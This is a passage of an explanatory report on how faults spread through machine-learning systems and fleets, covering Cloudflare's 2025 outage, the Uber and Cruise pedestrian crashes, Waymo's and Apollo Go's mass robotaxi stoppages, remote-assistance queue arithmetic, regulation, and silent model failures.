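| Cars, first design | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, second design | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, first design | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, second design | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

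Three of the four scores fell, and all four fell on a second measure based on positions as seen from above. Perfect disparities would have helped a great deal, so the problem was where this particular improvement occurred.

Distance equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels and a point 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. An error of one pixel moves the near point by about 0.3 metres and the far point by about 4.4 metres. The old model's training had penalised errors in distance, which gave the most weight to faraway points. The new training penalised errors in disparity, which made the model better within 20 metres and worse further out. Most cars in the pictures were relatively far away.

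This can't explain the result for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres. But the training data included pedestrians at all distances, and the data on distant ones had become noisier, which probably made it harder for the detectors to learn what a person looks like. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the improved disparity model did help, raising the scores from 30.5 to 34.2 and from 44.1 to 46.1.

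The losses for cars are only about one point, which random differences between training runs could explain, but the fall of nearly seven points for pedestrians is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment shows that a self-defeating improvement can happen in a realistic system, but not how common it is. Wu and colleagues say that better models often help the models that depend on them.

### Cloudflare's outage

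A fault can spread even when nobody has changed the model. The outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 happened in a digital system, but its chain of causes is unusually well documented in an account that Cloudflare (2025) published the same day. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program) rather than a person.

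At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing a database's permissions so that users could see the details of some underlying tables. A separate program regularly queried this database for a list of columns, which it used to build the feature file, the list of inputs the bot model uses. The query was not restricted to one part of the database, which had not mattered while only one part was visible. Once the underlying tables became visible, the query also returned duplicate rows from them.

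The feature file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that routes traffic had reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so the exact increase is unclear.) The newer version of the routing software could not handle an oversized file and crashed. Visitors to the websites of Cloudflare's customers saw error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring service, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected.

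Customers on the older version of the software saw no errors. But the model no longer produced proper scores, and every request got a bot score of zero. Websites that used this score to block bots therefore turned away many real people.

The program rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. The permissions change had reached only some of the database machines, so each new file was good or bad depending on which machines answered the query. Service came back and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault, so staff suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page went down at about the same time. It ran on another company's equipment, so its failure looked like further evidence of an attack.

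The first errors reached customers at 11:28. By 13:37 the staff were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had restored an old one everywhere by 14:30. The damage continued to spread after that, because a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30.

The original fault was the unstated assumption in the query, which was harmless until the permissions changed. Each later step then relied on the one before it being correct. The program didn't check for duplicates, the distribution system didn't test the file before sending it everywhere, and the routing software couldn't fall back on the previous file.

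### Tempe, 2018

A car has far less time to recover from a bad input. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

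The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, about 350 feet away. Its software then kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
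| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. The software had tracked the woman walking steadily towards the car's lane, but after each new label it handled her as a newly detected object. If a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that the object would follow its lane.

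The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict such a path from a pedestrian's steady movement. Uber trained its human operators to watch for people crossing this way, and the operators told investigators that they routinely saw it.

Because of the bad predictions, the planning software treated the car's path as clear. At about 44 mph, the strongest braking the software allowed would have stopped the car in roughly 40 metres. The car could have stopped in time if the planner had detected the danger a little over two seconds before the impact, but it did so only 1.2 seconds before.

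At that point another part of the design delayed the braking further. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this pause began. After the pause, the software calculated that even its maximum permitted braking couldn't prevent the collision. It was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

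Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved her, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed only to 30–35 mph under this limit, and to a little over 20 mph under the looser limit Uber adopted later.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which system should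 take priority.

The human operator was the other barrier. She had looked down towards her phone for most of the final six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. An operator who watches a car drive well for hours tends to lose concentration, which weakens this barrier.

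Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

### San Francisco, 2023

In the second crash, the pedestrian's label mattered much less than her position. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's conduct, and their January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

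After a collision, the car's software worked out which side had taken the impact and chose a response. A severe frontal collision called for an emergency stop, while a lesser one allowed the car to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over was meant to achieve a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. The table follows the error from one component to the next, with a barrier that might have stopped it at each point:

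| Component | What went wrong | Possible barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Object tracking | The pedestrian was so low and close that the relevant laser sensors saw only her raised leg, and the software lost her true position | Mark the position as unreliable |
| Collision detection | It used that position and reported a side impact | Check against the side camera, which showed her legs throughout |
| Choice of response | It chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop | Wait for remote assistance |
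| Map | A mislabelled lane edge meant the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane | Check the map against the sensors |
| Driving | The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph | Stop when the wheels meet unexpected resistance |

Only the last safeguard was in place. The body of the woman being dragged resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. That kept her from being dragged much further, although the software never recognised that a person was there.

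According to Quinn Emanuel's technical appendix, the unstable classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the pull-over, because the software treated every non-vehicle object as a possible person when choosing its response. So copying Uber's fix would not have prevented the dragging.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman puts more emphasis on the information the car should have retained. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), he notes that it tracked the pedestrian until after the Nissan hit her a few feet away, then behaved as if it had no record of her. The car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. Koopman argues that it should have needed their permission to move at all. Waiting about three more seconds would have let a person look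 at the scene.

Koopman and Exponent also differ in emphasis on the first impact. According to Exponent, the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, but that was the moment she landed in its lane, and a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman thinks a car with constant attention and fast reactions should have treated the collision in the next lane as a warning and slowed down sooner. The car began braking only a quarter of a second before it hit her. Exponent acknowledges that a human driver who had felt the impact would not have driven on without looking.

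The missing information then caused trouble at Cruise. The first video sent to remote assistance lasted three seconds and ended with the collision, so it did not show the dragging. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. Staff played, or tried to play, the full video for regulators that day but did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's DMV later suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

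Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the faulty response could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company said the car would have stayed where it was with the corrected software.

### What 150 other incidents involved

Three well-documented disasters can't show how often errors spread. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents from software that combines several AI components, such as a search program that finds documents and a language model that uses them to answer questions. They sorted the incidents by where the failure began:

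| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | The search index no longer matches the program that queries it |
| Generation | 31 | The language model invents facts when it receives irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | A slow outside service holds up every other component |
| Orchestration | 28 | The controlling program repeats a failed step endlessly |
| Integration | 24 | Two components encode text or numbers differently |

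In 34% of the incidents, a failure in one component grew worse as it passed through others. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new model, but the system still used the old model to process users' questions. The two models represented text differently, so the search returned irrelevant documents. The language model wrote fluent answers from those documents for nine days, until a user complained.

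Paul and Nandy included only incidents that had a documented cause and that either affected users or set off an alert to staff. Errors that a later component corrected before anyone noticed would mostly be missing, so the 34% is not the chance that a fault will spread. Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects, mostly related to two popular toolkits, and 53 from a small number of companies. None of the categories concerns cameras or wheels, and they warn that healthcare and self-driving systems may fail differently.

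Two details in the paper are also reasons for caution. It describes an incident in which 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 and failed an equality test, but standard software stores those two numbers identically. The two researchers who classified the incidents agreed closely, but only after two rounds of resolving disagreements.

Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components and deliberately introduced faults. Without protection, a failure reached 3.8 components on average. The average fell to 0.4 with circuit breakers, which cut off a component that keeps failing and send a fallback response. Checking the format of data passed between components prevented 92% of integration failures. Paul and Nandy designed both the faults and the defences, and tested them on a single system, so these figures are probably optimistic for other systems.

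The timing would also have to change for a car. The circuit breakers acted after five failures within 30 seconds, but the whole sequence in Tempe took 5.6 seconds. The quality checks added about 0.12 seconds to each request, and a car at 45 mph travels more than two metres in that time.

### Barriers between components

In each of the three detailed cases, a protective feature helped turn an error into a failure. Cloudflare's limit of 200 features protected its machines' memory, Uber's one-second pause prevented needless hard braking, and Cruise's pull-over was meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. Each worked as designed but acted on a false or late input. A safeguard therefore needs its own tests, including some with bad data from the rest of the system.

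Checking files from internal software as strictly as files from outside sources can protect a component. Cloudflare said after the outage that it would do this. Rejecting files with duplicates or more than 200 features would have caught the bad file. The component also needs a safe fallback when it rejects a file, and Cloudflare's routing software could have kept using the previous one. Cruise's software needed to compare the "side impact" message with other evidence, because the message was valid in form and would have passed this kind of check.

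Staged release limits the damage from faults that checks miss. Engineers send a change to a few machines, watch the results, and then extend it to the rest. Cloudflare was introducing its permissions change gradually, but it sent the feature files built from the changed database to the whole network at once, so the staging did little to limit the damage. The feature files were meant to spread quickly because bots change their behaviour quickly, but even a one-minute trial on a few machines would have revealed the crash.

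A short trial is unlikely to reveal a rare fault. If Cruise had tested its collision software on five cars that each drove 1,000 miles a week, then by its own estimate it would have waited between 38 and 385 years for one dangerous recurrence. Engineers have to look for such faults in simulation, or by asking what each component would do if its input were wrong.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. Cloudflare's staff spent about two hours finding out what to roll back, then restored most of the service within minutes of doing so. With entangled models, engineers may also have to restore several components together. If a team has retrained its pedestrian detector for a new disparity model, restoring only the old disparity model creates a new mismatch. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of each input until engineers have tested the new one with the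 models that use it, though maintaining several versions costs money and the frozen copy gradually goes out of date. After a car has hit a pedestrian, rollback can only help prevent further collisions.

Components can also pass on the uncertainty in their outputs. Suppose a car's planner assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless gentle slowdown and 1,000 to hitting a person. The classifier's most likely label for an object is a vehicle in the next lane, but it gives a 5% probability that the object is a person about to cross. Keeping the same speed then has an expected penalty of 50 (0.05 × 1,000), so the car should slow down. If the classifier passes on only the most likely label, the planner has no reason to slow down. In Tempe, the constantly changing label was itself a sign that the classification was uncertain.

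Passing probabilities to the planner helps only if they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. A classifier that gives a wrong label a probability of 99.9% will mislead the planner as badly as one that passes on only the label. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that calibration may also reduce the harm from updates, because a 5% from the new model then means the same as a 5% from the old one.

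A component also needs a safe default for when its output is uncertain, and which default is safe depends on where the car is. On a San Francisco street, a stopped car that can't reliably identify what it has hit can wait a few seconds for remote assistance. But in a live freeway lane, another vehicle might run into it during that wait.

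## How can one fault stop a whole fleet?

A stopped car that requests remote assistance may wait only a few seconds if a staff member is free. The wait is much longer if hundreds of cars request help at once. Cars in the same fleet are likely to do this because they share software, mobile networks, cloud servers and remote staff. When one event makes many units fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Unlike the components in the Cruise crash, the cars don't need to pass an error to one another.

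Suppose a fleet has 100 cars, each out of action 1% of the time (the numbers are invented). If the cars break down independently, one is stopped on average, and six or more are stopped at once in only about one hour in 1,900. If the cause is instead a shared server that fails for one hour in 100, each car is still out of action 1% of the time, but all 100 stop together. Reliability figures for individual cars would be the same in both cases, but a city could cope much more easily with the independent breakdowns.

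### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday in December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns, but sometimes a car first sent remote staff a request to confirm that it should go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and some cars stood waiting for an answer.

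The cars had few problems early in the blackout, but the requests built up as it continued into the evening, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo told the state in a January 2026 filing that its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63 manual retrievals. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure must be the number of stops, because only 829 Waymo cars were operating in the area, with an average of about two long stops each.

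The best account of the effects on emergency services is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on the city's dispatch records:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters reached the substation and had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance set out, met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late |
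| 5:28 p.m. | City staff called Waymo's hotline to ask it to move the car blocking the ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers called about another Waymo car, which was blocking a fire crew, and one was still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its service at about this time, as city staff called again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city received more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

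Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly, as he had needed to do on 8 June 2025 after five calls to the hotline brought no effective response.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers this an undercount because staff were too busy to record everything. It also acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars.

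Koopman, quoted by Fortune, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo couldn't help so many of them at once. Koopman also thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. The city's records support this criticism, since dispatchers were calling the hotline almost three hours before the suspension. Waymo told the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

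Management and software are harder to separate. Waymo had too few people available to answer the cars' requests, but its software determined when the cars made them. In a filing to the state, Tesla (2026) said that its ride-hailing cars completed all their trips that day. Tesla is a competitor with an interest in the comparison. Its cars used driver assistance, and each had a person at the wheel to decide when to cross, so none had to wait in a shared queue.

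### How the queue grows

A short calculation shows how a fleet can go from coping well to standing still. The numbers are invented, although the figure of 70 staff is realistic. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it had for each car.

Suppose a fleet has N cars. Each drives for Z minutes, stops to ask a question, waits R minutes for the answer and drives on. R includes the time a staff member spends on the question. A full cycle takes R + Z minutes, so the fleet makes N/(R + Z) requests a minute. Over a long enough period, this must equal X, the number of requests that staff answer per minute. Rearranging X = N/(R + Z) gives

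R = N/X − Z.

With 1,000 cars, 70 staff and 30 seconds per check, staff can answer at most 140 requests a minute. The result depends on how long each car can drive before it has to ask again:

| Driving time between requests | Requests answered per minute | Response time | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95 | 0.5 minutes | 48 |
| 5 minutes | 140 | 2.1 minutes | 300 |
| 2 minutes | 140 | 5.1 minutes | 720 |

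The formula with X = 140 applies only when all staff are always busy. At a driving time of 10 minutes, staff have time to spare and a car waits only about as long as the check takes, but the formula would give an impossible response time of −2.9 minutes. The queue starts to grow when the driving time falls below about 6.6 minutes. The formula also describes averages over a long period, so it doesn't apply to the first minutes of a blackout, while the queue is still building.

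Fleet size matters in the same way. If the cars drive for five minutes between requests, 70 staff answering 140 requests a minute can keep up with 770 cars, with 700 moving and 70 getting an answer. Staff can't keep more than 700 moving, so each car beyond 770 adds one to the number standing still. With 2,000 cars, 1,300 would be stationary. The company wouldn't notice this limit on an ordinary day, when cars seldom need help. This fits Waymo's explanation that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale.

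Conditions on real streets can be worse than calculated, because stopped cars can block each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, notes that some robotaxis in the images from San Francisco were blocking others. A car stuck behind another robotaxi still can't move if staff answer its request first. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays longer than a shortage of staff alone would have. He adds that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

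The calculation also helps to compare remedies. In the worst case in the table, with 720 cars standing still:

- If the company doubled its staff, 440 cars would stand still.
- If it withdrew half the cars, 220 of the remaining 500 would.
- If the cars could drive for eight minutes between requests instead of two, only 59 would.

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars contact remote staff less often. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Jain told the hearing that the company could now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars would not need to contact staff at dark traffic signals. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and began sorting problems by priority, but it would not say when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster responses.

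Without the check, a car may proceed when remote staff would have told it to wait. Every car also now depends on the same fleet-wide message, so a mistaken instruction from Waymo could reach all of them at once, much as Cloudflare's faulty file reached its whole network.

Withdrawing cars is slow because they have to cross more dark traffic signals on the way to a depot. This may be one reason reports of trouble peaked after Waymo suspended its service. The delay is also an argument for suspending service early, before the queue forms.

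### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, about 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that, according to the police, cars began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways at 8:57 p.m. Some stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. The police reported no injuries, but Chinese news outlets reported that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis.

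Passengers could open the doors, but a traffic officer quoted by Reuters said that some hesitated to get out. Their hesitation was understandable on an elevated expressway, where one passenger waited for nearly two hours, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

The police's preliminary finding was a broad one, "system failure", but others gave more specific explanations. Two days after the stoppage, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that unnamed experts thought a break in communications was the likely cause. Customer service told one passenger that there was a network fault. In July, 凤凰网科技 stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that their software had responded by stopping them where they were.

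A lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped at about the same time, but a faulty software update or a server failure could have looked the same from the street. The cause remains officially unexplained. On 2 April, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the specific cause or how it had corrected the problem. In November, AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu still listed only a "reported system failure".

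Long waits for remote staff and lost connections need different remedies. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars could reach the remote staff but had to wait for them. If Apollo Go's cars lost their connection altogether, more staff would not have helped.

A second mobile network would help with a lost connection, but it helps less if the same event can disable both networks. Suppose each network is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each network's downtime comes from events that disable both, such as a blackout, both are down about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often. Neither network helps if the connection to the cloud fails at the company's own servers.

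After the stoppage, China suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles, as Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported. The suspension had ended by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. That month it also updated its terms of service to list network faults, lost communications and power failures among the risks passengers accept when they book a ride.

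### Is a stopped car safe?

An industry insider, quoted by FintecDaily from the news site The Paper, defended the Wuhan cars' stoppage as probably a deliberate safety response to an unexpected situation. This is a reasonable design for a single car, because a car that can't tell what is around it is usually more dangerous moving than stationary. Cruise's car did its worst damage after it had stopped and moved off again.

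Smith argues that some stops should not count as safe. Cruise's car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition," a term from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE. Smith has been trying for four years to add a minimum level of safety for stopped vehicles to the definition. Without one, a company can call a stop in the middle of an intersection a minimal risk condition because the car is no longer moving.

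The argument also affects how much automation a company can claim. On J3016's scale of 0 to 5, a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when it can't handle a situation, while a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith says a car is properly level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for remote assistance, but arguably level 3 if it would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not. Level 3 would be an awkward label for a driverless taxi, which has nobody at the wheel to take over.

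A minimum standard would be hard to write as a fixed rule, such as a requirement to leave the traffic lane, because a car with a failed motor may have to stop where it is, even with a human driver. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for this. Stopping at a dark traffic signal while other drivers go through would still count against a working car, but engineers and regulators would have to agree on what a human driver would do in less obvious cases.

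The number of stopped cars also matters. As an invented example, suppose that stopped cars block one junction in 100, chosen at random, and that an ambulance's route passes through ten junctions. That route is blocked about 10% of the time, and both it and a second route through ten other junctions are blocked about 1% of the time. If stopped cars block one junction in ten, the first route is blocked about 65% of the time, and both are blocked about 42% of the time. A stop that does little harm when one car makes it can therefore become dangerous when a whole fleet does. Waymo's favourable crash record doesn't measure this danger, because a stationary car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

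China is preparing a mandatory national standard that addresses the car's dependence on outside help. 凤凰网科技 reports that, under a draft completed on 16 June 2026, the car's own system must carry out a reasonable control strategy when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, and can't leave the problem to remote staff. If a standard like this had applied in Wuhan, and if the press accounts of a lost connection are right, Baidu would have had to show that its cars could handle the loss by themselves. The rule would change little, however, if regulators accept stopping in a fast lane as a reasonable strategy.

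### The Fourth of July and California's rules

Waymo's cars caused another jam in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the city for the fireworks. More than 30 of the cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that Waymo said some cars had to be towed after their batteries died in the heavy traffic.

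This time the shared causes were crowds and congestion. Electric cars that spend hours in the same jam can run out of power at about the same time, and each stranded car makes the jam worse. The fix for dark signals could do little about this. Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, described a simpler chain reaction, in which cars travel in a line and those behind the first one stop if it can't determine what to do.

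Some of that night's trouble came from the city's transport agency, which also apologised for failures in its service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo pointed out that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches.

In mid-July, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for tougher standards. Lurie wanted companies to prove that their cars could handle large crowds and emergencies, and to share more information before, during and after major events. He also asked for a working manual override, which is meant to let police and firefighters move a car themselves, because Waymo's had reportedly not worked as designed on 4 July.

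California had already adopted several relevant rules. The DMV updated its regulations on 28 April (Assembly Committee on Transportation, 2026). Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV. When officials temporarily close an area to driverless cars, any car inside has two minutes to leave, according to a California Legislature analysis. A bill called SB 1246 would go further by requiring enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote assistance sessions, according to CalMatters. In August, the bill was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

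| Requirement | Problem it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to first responders within 30 seconds | Long waits on the hotline | Staff answer the call but can't move the car |
| Leave an area within two minutes of an order | Cars blocking a fire or crash scene | The car is stuck in a jam or waiting for an answer |
| Enough capacity for simultaneous sessions (SB 1246) | Too many requests at once | There are enough connections but too few staff |

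The 30-second rule would be a great improvement on a 53-minute call, but it applies to calls from people. It doesn't limit how long a car may wait for a response to its own request, and those waits left Waymo's cars standing at intersections in December.

State regulators still let Waymo expand after 4 July. On 14 August, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, allowed Waymo to carry paying passengers in more of northern and southern California. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that the commission's staff had asked Waymo in May how it would protect passengers and the public during major disruptions, and found the response sufficient. The document doesn't mention 4 July. San Diego's public transport operator had objected to the expansion, citing the December blackout, but the staff replied that the DMV was responsible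 for the safety of driverless cars on the road.

In February, San Francisco asked the commission to make emergency planning an early priority in its new rules for driverless taxis. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision published in September, covers permits, airports and vehicle requirements, among other topics, but not emergency planning. The commission had not finished the rules, so it could still address emergency planning later.

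A federal bill that Representative Kevin Mullin announced in July would require companies to prepare emergency response plans and run a 24-hour hotline for public officials. It would also have NHTSA develop national emergency standards. KQED notes that the bill provides no extra money for training police and firefighters.

Banning robotaxis during big events would be simpler. According to ABC7 San Francisco, Smith said this could work in the short term in some situations, but hospital technicians and night cleaners still have to get to work and back. Withdrawing robotaxis in an emergency does more harm as more people rely on them.

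Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, would instead add permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Cummings also wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure. SFMTA likewise asked for emergency requirements that increase with fleet size. The queue calculation supports this approach, because a team large enough for 770 cars can be far too small for 2,000. Before approving a larger fleet, a regulator could ask how many cars the company's staff could keep moving if every car needed help after two minutes of driving. The invented company's 70 staff could keep 280 cars moving, however many it owns.

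## Why do these failures stay hidden, and what finds them?

Dispatchers soon call when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, but an eye-screening model may start missing diseased eyes without prompting any complaints. Ordinary software monitoring is poorly suited to finding silent failures like this.

### How a wrong model can look healthy

Often nobody learns the right answer for the cases that matter most. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people a month, 100 of them have eye disease, and only those whom the model flags see a specialist. Then dirt on the camera lowers all the model's scores:

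| | Clean camera | Dirty camera |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 55 |

The specialist still finds disease in half the patients who arrive, and now has a shorter waiting list. The clinic doesn't have the figures in the last row, because nobody examines the people the model cleared.

In other fields, people do find out whether a prediction was right, but late. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. Doctors typically scan these infants every three to six months for several years, so it can take several years to find out that a prediction was wrong.

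Averages can hide failures in a small group. If a model is 90% accurate for everyone and then drops to 50% for a group that makes up 5% of patients, its overall accuracy falls only to 88%.

Treatment also distorts the record. If a sepsis model fails to flag a patient, but a doctor notices the infection and treats it in time, the patient may never meet the formal criteria for sepsis. The model's miss is then recorded as a correct prediction. Likewise, a correct alert that leads to successful treatment can look like a false alarm. New treatments can also make a model's risk estimates wrong for many patients at once, as statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, have done to models of heart disease (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

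The usual dashboard doesn't show these failures. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), engineers traditionally track measures such as a service's availability, response time and error rate. A program that answered "no disease" for every photograph would do well on all three. During Cloudflare's 2025 outage, its older software gave every request a bot score of zero but returned no errors.

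### How many failures are silent?

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tried to count them. Bajaj classed an incident as silent if no monitoring alert fired and people discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The paper's abstract describes 50 real-world incidents, but 14 of these are composites that Bajaj put together from anonymised company cases. Of the 36 incidents from public sources, 19 (53%) were silent:

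| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 |

Evaluation failures are silent by definition here, because the part that failed is the one that should have detected the problem. Excluding them, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents were silent, or 45%. For the silent share of all 36 incidents, the 95% interval would be 37% to 68% even if the sample were random, which it was not. Bajaj relied on sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and press reports, which over-represent severe cases. A second engineer independently labelled the type of failure in 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but the paper reports no such check on which incidents were silent.

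The true share could well be higher. *FailureAtlas* (2026), which catalogues faults in the systems that run language models, argues that public records under-represent silent failures because most organisations cannot detect them.

Neither source is much help with cameras, clinics or roads. Bajaj's incidents mostly involve language models, such as an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. One example, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, is not usually considered machine learning. The paper discusses only one self-driving car case, a Waymo error related to lighting. Failures of physical systems are easier to notice when they end in a collision or a traffic jam, but a slowly drifting sensor is probably as hard to notice as a chatbot's mistake.

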